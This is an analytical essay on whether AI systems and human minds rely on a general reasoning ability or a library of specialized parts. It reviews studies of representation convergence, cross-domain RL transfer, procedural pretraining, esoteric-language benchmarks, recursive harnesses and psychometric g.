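Kumar and colleagues' evidence for language models comes mainly from behavior. Asked to count three pencils, two pens and four erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered nine in all three attempts. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it could have had either a single method of counting or enough separate ones. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign of separate mechanisms,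 although the model may also have changed neighboring words to keep the sentence grammatical.

The skull experiment is a weak test of the argument from shared structure because the network had only one picture to learn. If it had to draw thousands of different skulls, storing the two halves separately would take much more capacity. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, up to trillions, and they leave open whether the network would ever learn symmetry or just build more fractured representations.

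### Do different networks come to see the same world?

If learning many tasks pushes networks toward shared structure, networks with different designs and training data should represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one reality, and that different models' representations converge as the models grow and improve.

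The main measure used by Huh and colleagues starts with a large set of captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represents most similarly. If three of those ten captions belong to pictures the vision model picked, the score is 0.3. They found that better language models overlapped more with vision models, though even the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

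Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. If each new task ruled out half of the remaining candidates, for example, fewer than one in a thousand would be left after ten tasks. This argument is close to premise 3, but like the argument that reality corrects predictors, it can't rule out a large enough bundle of heuristics without a simplicity bias, which they argue for separately.

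It is also unclear what the representations are supposed to converge to. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Huh and colleagues describe a model of the world in which the similarity of two events a and b matches their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than by chance. If thunder and lightning each occurred in 1% of scenes and together in 0.5%, they would coincide 50 times as often as chance predicts, giving a PMI of ln 50, or about 3.9. The paper accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

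Other critics question the measurements. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbor measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, also challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible matches grows.

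Even perfect agreement between models' representations would support only part of the argument from shared structure. Similar representations of dogs and thunder would be useful to reuse across problems, but two systems can have the same representations and still solve problems by completely different methods.

### What lies close to a trained model

*Neural Thickets*, by Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola, examines models whose weights are close to those of a trained model, rather than tracing individual circuits. The researchers took language models from the Qwen2.5 family and made 500 altered copies of each, adding a small random number to every weight. They then tested the copies.

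None of the changed versions of the smallest model, which had half a billion weights, did as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the largest model, which had 32 billion weights, 64% did at least as well. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Even a change with no real effect would match or beat the original about half the time by luck, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound. But versions that beat the original by at least five percentage points also became more common in larger models.

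Gan and Isola then asked whether the better versions were generalists or specialists. They ranked all 500 on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on different tasks).

D would be 0 if the same versions were best at every task, and 1 if a version's success on one task were unrelated to its success on the others. D rose with model size, so the nearby versions were mostly specialists, and a version that did well on mathematics might do badly on chemistry. If one general ability limited performance on all seven tasks, many random changes should have raised or lowered all the scores together.

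But some of the specialization is superficial. In one experiment, researchers chose the best 50 of 3,000 altered versions of a model with 3 billion weights and combined their GSM8K answers by vote. This corrected 19.0% of the test questions only by putting the answer in the required format, and 12.3% by improving the reasoning. A specialist may therefore be a version that writes its answers in the format a particular test requires.

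The experiments also suggest that varied training matters. When a small network had learned to continue many kinds of curve, including waves, lines and steps, small changes to its weights could turn it into a useful specialist in straight lines. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect at them, and small changes to an untrained network produced no good solutions. In this case, diverse training produced a network that was easy to adapt to each task, but not a single method that was best at all of them.

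### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

OthelloGPT contains both a general part and local rules. It uses the same representation of the board for every possible move, while separate neurons respond to particular patterns on the board. Claude also adds numbers by combining a reusable path for the last digit with a rough estimate of the total. Researchers will tend to find rules when they examine single neurons and shared representations when they look for information that many rules use.

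It can also be hard to tell a bundle of heuristics from a procedure that runs in parallel. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves loops through local checks one at a time. If the checks all ran at once, they would look like many small, unrelated rules. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description can generate the whole list. One can for the 1,036 Othello patterns, but the network may still store each pattern separately. If so, it hasn't gained the savings in description length that the argument from shared structure depends on, and it couldn't apply the rule to a larger board.

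The design of transformers may force OthelloGPT to rely on rules that are probably right and to correct mistakes later. Another commenter noted that working out an Othello board in the obvious way takes up to 60 sequential steps, one per move, because each flip depends on who owned the pieces before. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, and it can't feed the board it has worked out for one turn into its calculation of the next.

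*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, takes the strongest opposing position, that neural networks contain only heuristics. Yet it also says that some heuristics use the outputs of others, and that networks generalize by combining heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training. Heuristics that work this way are a library of shared parts by the definitions used here.

All the detailed circuits described above come from small networks or from language models that are at least a year and a half old. Most of the experiments required an answer in a single step, whereas current models can write out their reasoning. A model that writes out the addition of two 20-digit numbers can use the school method, working from right to left and carrying the 1s, even if it uses a stored rule to find that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

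## Does training on one kind of problem improve performance on others?

According to premise 4, a system trained on enough tasks will do well in domains that its training left out. A good score in a domain supports this only if the training data didn't cover that domain, so a clean test requires knowing what the data contained. It also requires a control, a second copy of the system trained for equally long on something else.

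Testing whether training on one kind of problem improves performance on another requires a control, such as a copy of the model trained on something else. Suppose a model scores 40% on legal questions, and 50% after a week of training on mathematics. If another copy scores 49% after a week of crossword puzzles, then little of the gain was specific to mathematics. Almost any practice might have taught the model to finish its answers and put them where the grading program looks for them.

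### Agents in generated worlds

DeepMind ran an early large test in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and movable objects. A program generated the terrain and the goals. By 2021 each agent had practiced about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and DeepMind then tested the agents on games they had not practiced, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward in nearly all of these games. After half an hour of extra training, they also learned some harder games that agents trained from scratch did not learn at all.

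In 2023 DeepMind added hidden rules to the worlds, such as one that turns two objects into a third when they touch. A new agent had to discover these rules by experiment. Over a few attempts at an unfamiliar task, it improved about as fast as human players, without any change to its weights.

These results fit premise 3 well, since varied practice produced a reusable way of exploring. But every held-out game had the same physics, controls and kinds of goals as the practice games. The agents learned to play XLand games in general, much as a transformer trained on enough lists of numbers learns regression in general.

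### From mathematics to other subjects

Language models allow a wider test because they can attempt almost any task that can be written as text. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitating correct solutions that a larger model had written. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

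| Kind of test | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

RL on mathematics raised scores on all four tests of other reasoning, but about two thirds of the total gain came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The copy trained by imitation scored even higher on that test, at 68.6%. Such a large jump under both methods suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the required form. On the other three tests, RL added 15.1 points in graduate-level science, 10.9 in programming and 2.6 on medical exam questions.

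The same planning test distorts the transferability index, a summary measure that Huan and colleagues propose. The index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. A second imitating copy, trained on solutions without long reasoning, got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, although its programming and medical scores fell. The index was high because the copy improved only a little in mathematics while its planning score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%.

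The losses from imitation are easier to interpret. On a test of following instructions, the imitating copy in the table dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the RL copy scored 70.0%. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between RL and imitation among more than 20 published models. They also measured how much training changed each copy's internal activity on mathematics problems, which was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for imitation. In RL a model learns from its own attempts, so there is less need to change how it writes. The words that became more likely after RL were often connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task.

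So training by imitation can damage unrelated skills, and RL mostly avoids this. It is unclear from this experiment whether training on mathematics in particular helps with other subjects, because the experiment did not include a copy trained on something else for equally long.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) addresses the formatting problem, at least for one test. The paper describes a small model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested on GSM8K's school math problems, where it already gave its answers in the right form. RL raised the score from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone produced a score of 82%. This looks like real transfer, though only from one kind of mathematics to another.

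### What a control reveals

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, so each copy serves as a control for the others. The logic problems concern islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles come in 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

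| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The copy of the model trained on mathematics gained 25.7 points in mathematics, but a copy trained on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers gained 24.2, so the first gain can't all be credited to practicing mathematics. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in **pretraining**, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and that RL on almost anything brings it out.

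Other findings support this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. Random rewards have also raised mathematics scores, mainly in Qwen models. Because random rewards carry no information, those gains can't come from a lesson in the practice problems.

The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but all the copies started between 8% and 11%. They must often have failed to give a usable answer. The copies trained on mathematics and logic ended at 19.6% and 21.5%, still below the guessing rate, so their gains could have come entirely from giving usable answers more often.

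The logic and puzzle results are more informative, because pretraining had apparently prepared the model less well for those domains. Training on other domains raised logic scores by 4 to 13 points, compared with 77 points from training on logic itself. For puzzles, training on other domains added 2 to 4 points, compared with 27 from training on puzzles. Training therefore did transfer between domains, but the gains were much smaller than those from direct training.

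Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found nearly the same pattern with six domains and two larger models. Training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but hardly helped with logic, predicting a program's output, or answering questions about tables. Even in mathematics and programming, it helped much less on harder tests than on easy ones.

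A reasoning skill can be narrow, as a comparison by Cheng and colleagues shows. Solving a zebra puzzle means working out from a list of clues who lives in which house and who owns which pet. Three models with 7 billion weights, which other groups had trained mostly on mathematics and science, scored between 0.07% and 1% on these puzzles. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 39.4%.

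They also checked whether RL teaches a model anything new. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On a mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had apparently made correct solutions more frequent without letting the model solve more problems. On zebra puzzles, however, the trained models solved more than the original models.

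If premise 4 holds, training on all six domains should help with a seventh. Cheng and colleagues included two tests outside their training domains, one on following instructions and one on mixed tasks. Their smaller model outscored two of its three comparison models on the mixed tasks, but only one on instructions. Their larger model, with 32 billion weights, outscored both of its comparison models, by 0.2 and 5.5 points. The comparison is rough because the models differed in more than the variety of their training, but it shows no large benefit from training on six domains.

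### When practice elsewhere does harm

Training on one kind of problem can also worsen performance on another. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of all difficulty levels and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored higher on a mathematics competition (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on simple programming tasks (73.1% against 82.3%).

The order of subjects also matters. Yang and colleagues trained a model only on science, and it scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%. When mathematics came before science, the score was 40.8%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic from the start gave 40.0% in science and a logic score 7.2 points higher than training on logic alone. It is hard to tell from these results whether mathematics helps or harms science. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes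 choosing the next training domain by whether its gradients would also improve the others, which means measuring transfer throughout training.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested agents that act over many steps. They trained a model in one of four text environments (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. In preliminary experiments, scores in the unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose, so the researchers looked mainly for ways to limit this drop.

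Practice on Sokoban led to better results in the laboratory than practice in the household did, even though the household and the laboratory look alike. In both, the agent opens containers, picks up objects and moves between rooms. The benefit of practice depended on how much information the agent had to sort through and how much planning the task required.

That supports the argument from shared structure, because the benefit varied with the mental work required rather than the subject matter. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, but Liu and colleagues also tested one of the two factors directly. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, without changing the task, consistently improved its results in other environments. Letting the model reason step by step also protected its performance in other environments, even when it didn't improve performance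 in the training environment.

### Learning from patterns without meaning

All the RL studies above started from models already trained on an enormous amount of text. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has published their weights but not their training data. A cleaner test has to begin at an earlier stage of training.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, took language models with no prior training and first trained them on moving patterns in a 12-by-12 grid. Each cell in the grid changes according to the cells around it, as in the Game of Life. A different small, random neural network supplied the rule for each sequence of grids, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary text, program code or mathematical writing.

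This experiment meets all three conditions. The training data are known, grids of numbers contain no language, and control networks first trained on something else for the same number of tokens and the same computing time. The measure was perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. Starting with the grids lowered perplexity by 4% to 6% in most comparisons. The largest network, with 3 billion weights, needed about 61 billion tokens of text to reach the perplexity that a network without the extra stage reached after 98 billion.

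Starting with the grids also worked better than starting with real text, even when Lee and colleagues used ten times as much text as grid data in the first stage. The gain can't come from learning facts or how people explain things, because the grids contain neither. Most of the benefit came through the attention layers, while the multilayer perceptrons seemed to hold knowledge more specific to each domain.

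This is real transfer between domains with nothing visible in common, but it is small. On GSM8K, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The gain was larger on a varied collection of reasoning tasks, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts, while the gain in programming could have been chance. The networks also still had to train on text before they could do anything with it. Premise 4 requires competence in a domain that training left out, not just faster learning once training on that domain begins.

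Simpler starting patterns worked best for code, while more complex ones worked best for mathematics and general text. For code, strings of nested brackets did about as well as the grids, probably because code contains so much nesting. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that particular kinds of algorithmic data improve particular skills, and *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that such data can supply abilities that ordinary text does not. If training on any structured data strengthened one master process, the choice of data should matter less, so models seem more likely to be learning a collection of parts that different tasks share.

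### Which documents teach a model to reason?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) started with a model's answers and searched for the training documents that had influenced them. They used a sample of 5 million documents from the training data of two models made by the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

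The researchers measured each document's influence with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much more or less likely an answer would be if training had given the document slightly more weight. An exact measurement would require removing the document and retraining the model, which would take too much computation to repeat 5 million times. To check the method, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

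Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The influential documents were mostly different for each factual question. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but almost never for mathematical questions. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with the others, often because it showed the formula or contained code for it.

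The models had therefore learned a method from some documents and applied it to new numbers, rather than just looking up stored answers. But a method for calculating slopes only helps with slope problems. Ruis and colleagues found this reuse within each type of problem, and they leave open whether models can learn to solve several types from one kind of document. They suggest code as a candidate because it was heavily overrepresented among the documents that most influenced the models' reasoning.

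### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Another approach is to test models on something hardly anyone has written about. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, asked five leading models to solve 80 programming problems in languages invented mainly as jokes or curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of numbers and change them by one. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. A program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, the researchers found about 685,000 projects labeled Python, 2,028 labeled Brainfuck and 11 labeled Shakespeare.

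The problems were ordinary, and the best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. All five obscure languages can in principle express the same solutions, and the prompt included the full documentation. These are the best results across all models and prompting methods in the benchmark's May 2026 revision.

| Language | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| Python and JavaScript | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% |
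| Brainfuck | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | 0% |

The top score of 11.2% came from solving nine problems. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels in any of the five languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average, which could be chance. Showing the model what its program did and letting it try again, up to five times, helped more.

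In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the best model usually wrote programs that ran. It typically recognized the right algorithm but made mistakes translating it into the language's few commands. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of its attempts broke the rules of the language and never ran. General knowledge of algorithms did carry over, but it helped little without fluency in the language. A system with a strong general procedure should be able to learn much of that fluency from the language's manual.

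It is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from unfamiliarity. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, and an expert Python programmer with a Brainfuck manual would struggle too. A fairer comparison would be an equally rare language that is pleasant to use. They mention an earlier study of rare languages derived from Python, where adding examples to the prompt raised the score in one language from 16.7% to 30.8%. The models also couldn't run their own programs, so they couldn't write a translator from Python, which is how many engineers would approach the task. All five models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what those newer models can do.

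### Can the surrounding program supply the generality?

A language model usually runs inside a program called a **harness**, which decides what text the model sees, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. In July 2026 Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argued that the harness can do much of the generalizing. In a longer paper that November, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that transformers are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar skills. In an ordinary harness, everything the model has done so far accumulates in its input, until the input as a whole is unlike anything in its training.

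The proposed remedy is a recursive harness that stores the long input outside the model. The main model writes a short program that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. Each copy then gets a short, ordinary question even if the whole task is new. Similarly, starting each subproblem with an empty context kept small transformers from learning shortcuts in nested arithmetic.

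Zhang and colleagues trained a model in this harness on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. As its training scores rose, its scores on the long versions rose closely with them, while the same model without a harness improved much less on the long versions. The strategy also carried over to other subjects when the tasks could be broken into parts in the same way. Practice at sorting a long list of questions by topic helped the model find spam in a collection of messages, and practice at matching essays by writing style helped it match related mathematics problems.

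They then tried eight difficult benchmarks that did not share the structure of the practice tasks. The table shows the average scores of two models.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive harness, RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive harness, RL on tasks built to resemble the benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

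For the newer model, the harness alone added 15.6 points, and practice on dissimilar tasks added only 2.4 more. The older model did worse with the harness than without it, and practice only brought it back to about where it had started. The larger gains came from practice tasks that another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had designed to require the same strategies as the benchmarks. So the models learned a way of dividing up tasks, which transferred only to tasks that can be divided the same way.

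Another experiment tested whether a model can combine strategies it has learned. The model had to solve four tasks in a row, each unlocking the next, all drawn from a set it could almost always solve one at a time. In one long session, it finished 55.2% of the chains. Advising it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each one lowered this to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. Although the model could already solve the tasks individually, it needed training to combine them more reliably.

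A strategy that spreads to everything that looks similar might also spread to tasks where it is wrong. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) checked for this. A model can count the emails that contain a link by splitting the emails into pieces, counting in each piece, and adding the counts. The same method fails for the number of different senders, because anyone who appears in two pieces gets counted twice. The trained model made this mistake no more often than the untrained one. However, the test used only 13 pairs of tasks, and one accuracy measure changed by nearly 0.4 when Hurley changed only the random seed.

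Others doubt that transformers need the help. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary networks learn to combine skills as data and model size grow, if training covers the space of possible tasks well enough. The dispute is about how much coverage is enough. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, showed that the data needed to chain two steps grows at least with the square of the number of items. With ten times as many items, a network would need at least a hundred times as many examples. A large enough collection of text would cover common combinations well, but it might not cover rare ones.

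A harness can be general too. *Meta-Harness* describes one, found by a computer search, that raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The search had used none of those models. Whether the generality is in the weights or in a few hundred lines of code around them matters for premise 3, that training a network will produce a general procedure without anyone writing it. It may not matter much for forecasting what AI systems will do.

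### Research mathematics and old ciphers

The controlled studies use small or medium-sized models, and only the leading companies can run such studies on the largest ones. Meanwhile, the largest models have produced results that look like large-scale transfer. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025.

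In the same months, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to *"Mixed feelings": AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026). The engineer Carter Church decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had solved most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

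Believers in a common core can point out that no training text contained the solution to a cipher that nobody had solved. Old ciphers also have almost no commercial value, so a company would have little reason to train a model for them. Sharma and Chopra use the same reasoning to argue that obscure programming languages lie outside the training data. If their reasoning is sound, it should apply to old ciphers too, and this time the models succeeded. Reading an enciphered letter in old French takes some knowledge of the language and of code-making habits, and persistence in testing guesses, which is close to what premise 4 describes.

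Those who expect models to learn many separate skills can answer that each of these ingredients is well documented. Books and websites explain how to break the classic kinds of cipher, and many old letters are available. A program can also generate unlimited new ciphers and check the answers automatically, so they would be easy to use as practice for RL. OpenAI has not published what GPT-6 Astra trained on, so outsiders can't tell whether it had such practice. The same is true of FrontierMath, and developers also train their models on mathematics more than on almost anything else. A near-perfect score there shows that a model can solve new problems in a field it has practiced heavily, as the XLand agents did with new games.

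The ciphers are the better evidence of the two because success depended less on deep knowledge of one heavily trained subject. They also bear on the claim that models combine known skills poorly, because breaking an unsolved cipher requires combining several such skills in an order that no textbook gives. Success at this is hard to reconcile with a bundle of heuristics that share nothing. But a library of shared parts could manage it, as long as the training data covered both old French and code-breaking.

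## Do human intelligence and AI test scores point to a single general ability?

Advocates of a common core can point to one existing example, the human brain. Soares notes that evolution selected brains for finding food, raising children and dealing with neighbors, and people with such brains later landed on the Moon. So the brain must contain something that works far outside the conditions that shaped it, as premise 4 predicts for AI.

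But brains much like ours existed for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, so the brain alone can't explain the landing. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the rest to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass on part of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one in the same period. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning outlives the person, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. These inputs are guesses, but if the estimated ratio were 100 times too high, culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast.

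On this account, humans widened what Pope calls their training data over many generations until it covered rocketry, rather than generalizing to rocketry from life on the savanna. The engineers of the 1960s had studied calculus and ballistics and could learn from many failed rockets. Pope concludes that the human example gives no reason to expect sudden jumps in an AI's generality unless its training data grow to match.

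Pope's reply only partly undermines the example. Culture can pass on only what somebody has already worked out, and Isaac Newton worked out his theory of gravity without a textbook on it. People can also learn calculus from a book, although evolution never selected for that, and a chimpanzee with the same book can't. So the human case is good evidence that a general learner is possible, one that can pick up almost any skill from suitable material. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, which requires competence in domains that training left out. A language model trained on the textbooks is comparable to the engineer rather than the hunter.

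### Many specialized mechanisms

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind consists of many specialized mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem that mattered to our ancestors, such as choosing food, recognizing faces or detecting cheats. They doubt that the mind is mainly a general learner.

Part of their case is theoretical. Success means different things in different problems, so a rule for choosing fruit doesn't help in choosing a mate. Some consequences also appear too late for anyone to learn from them. For example, a person can't find out by trial and error in one lifetime that children of close relatives tend to be less healthy, so an aversion to incest had to evolve.

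Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over A and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. In another version, the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 21, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see at once that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two puzzles have the same logical form, so someone who relied on a general procedure for logic should find them equally easy. They conclude that people have a mechanism specifically for catching those who break social rules.

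Other psychologists dispute this reading. In the first puzzle people test whether a rule is true, while in the second they accept the rule and look for violations. Looking for violations may be easier for reasons unrelated to cheating. Students of logic do learn to solve the card version. The experiment shows that people reason better about some content than others, which is compatible with a slow general ability alongside faster special ones.

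The Moon landing is harder to explain if the mind is purely specialized, because our ancestors didn't face problems in orbital mechanics. Defenders of that view can reply that engineers combined old mechanisms for judging space, counting, handling tools and talking, and that writing preserved the results. The mind would then be a set of mechanisms reused across problems, and the landing alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a general problem-solving procedure.

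### The general factor

Psychologists have another reason to believe in a single ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at mentally rotating shapes or remembering lists of digits. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between a wide range of human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

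Researchers summarize such correlations with a **general factor**, usually called g. One common method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In humans the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ. This share mostly restates the average correlation. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains a share of

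r + (1 − r) / K.

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 54%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern in test scores, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g is a real mental capacity that causes the pattern, such as the brain's speed or efficiency. Psychological g would support the argument from shared structure.

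### Correlation without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without any such cause. Suppose the mind has N small, independent abilities, so that being good at one says nothing about the others. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of their levels. If one test uses a share p of the abilities and another uses a share q, they will have about Npq abilities in common. Only these contribute to the covariance, while the variances of the two scores are proportional to Np and Nq. The correlation is therefore

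Npq / √(Np × Nq) = √(pq).

If there are 1,000 independent abilities and two tests each use a random 500, the tests share 250 abilities on average and correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the level psychologists observe. The first principal component of twelve such tests would explain about 54% of the variance, even though the model contains no general ability.

Thomson's model also weakens some of the best evidence for psychological g. Krakauer cites a study in which separately designed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95, which seems to show that they all measured the same thing. But Thomson's model predicts nearly the same result. If every test uses a random half of the abilities, the total scores on two sets of K tests correlate at K / (K + 1), or about 0.95 for sets of 20. With enough tests, any total comes close to measuring the sum of all the abilities.

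The abilities in Thomson's model are equivalent to a library of shared parts. If no two tests shared a part, the correlations in the model would be zero. So within this model, positive correlations count against a bundle of heuristics but don't favor a general procedure over a library.

A later model removes even the shared parts. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed **mutualism**, in which abilities begin independently and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what the arithmetic teacher explains. In the model, the final level of ability i is

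xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone and mᵢⱼ is how much ability j supports it. Suppose each of two abilities adds half its own level to the other. A child who would have reached 10 in both on their own ends up with 20 in both. Another child, whose vocabulary alone would have reached 16, ends up with 28 in vocabulary and 24 in arithmetic. The second child's advantage in arithmetic comes entirely from words. With ten abilities, support of only 7.5% between each pair is enough to produce correlations of about 0.5.

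Under mutualism, two skills can correlate strongly even if the finished skills use completely separate mechanisms. What they shared was their history.

### General intelligence in animals

A general factor in other species would suggest that evolution produces general intelligence repeatedly, and that it isn't peculiar to humans who go to school. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested mice on several learning tasks and found that mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too. Ilić and Gignac cite similar findings in orangutans, dogs and deer.

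Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed this literature and concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, though researchers still need to confirm their interpretation of the factor. Burkart et al. favor a mixed picture that includes some specialized mechanisms. Primary modules develop automatically and have fixed content, while secondary modules begin as learned skills and become automatic with practice. Reading, for example, is too recent to have evolved, but practiced readers can't look at a word without reading it.

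A fast, narrow skill in an adult may be the product of a general learner, which complicates the case for specialized mechanisms. The same is true of narrow circuits in trained neural networks. But a person's brain contains both the general learner and the skills, whereas in an AI system, gradient descent does most of the learning and stops when training ends. The finished network could therefore consist of secondary modules alone. It needs a general learner of its own only to the extent that it learns in context.

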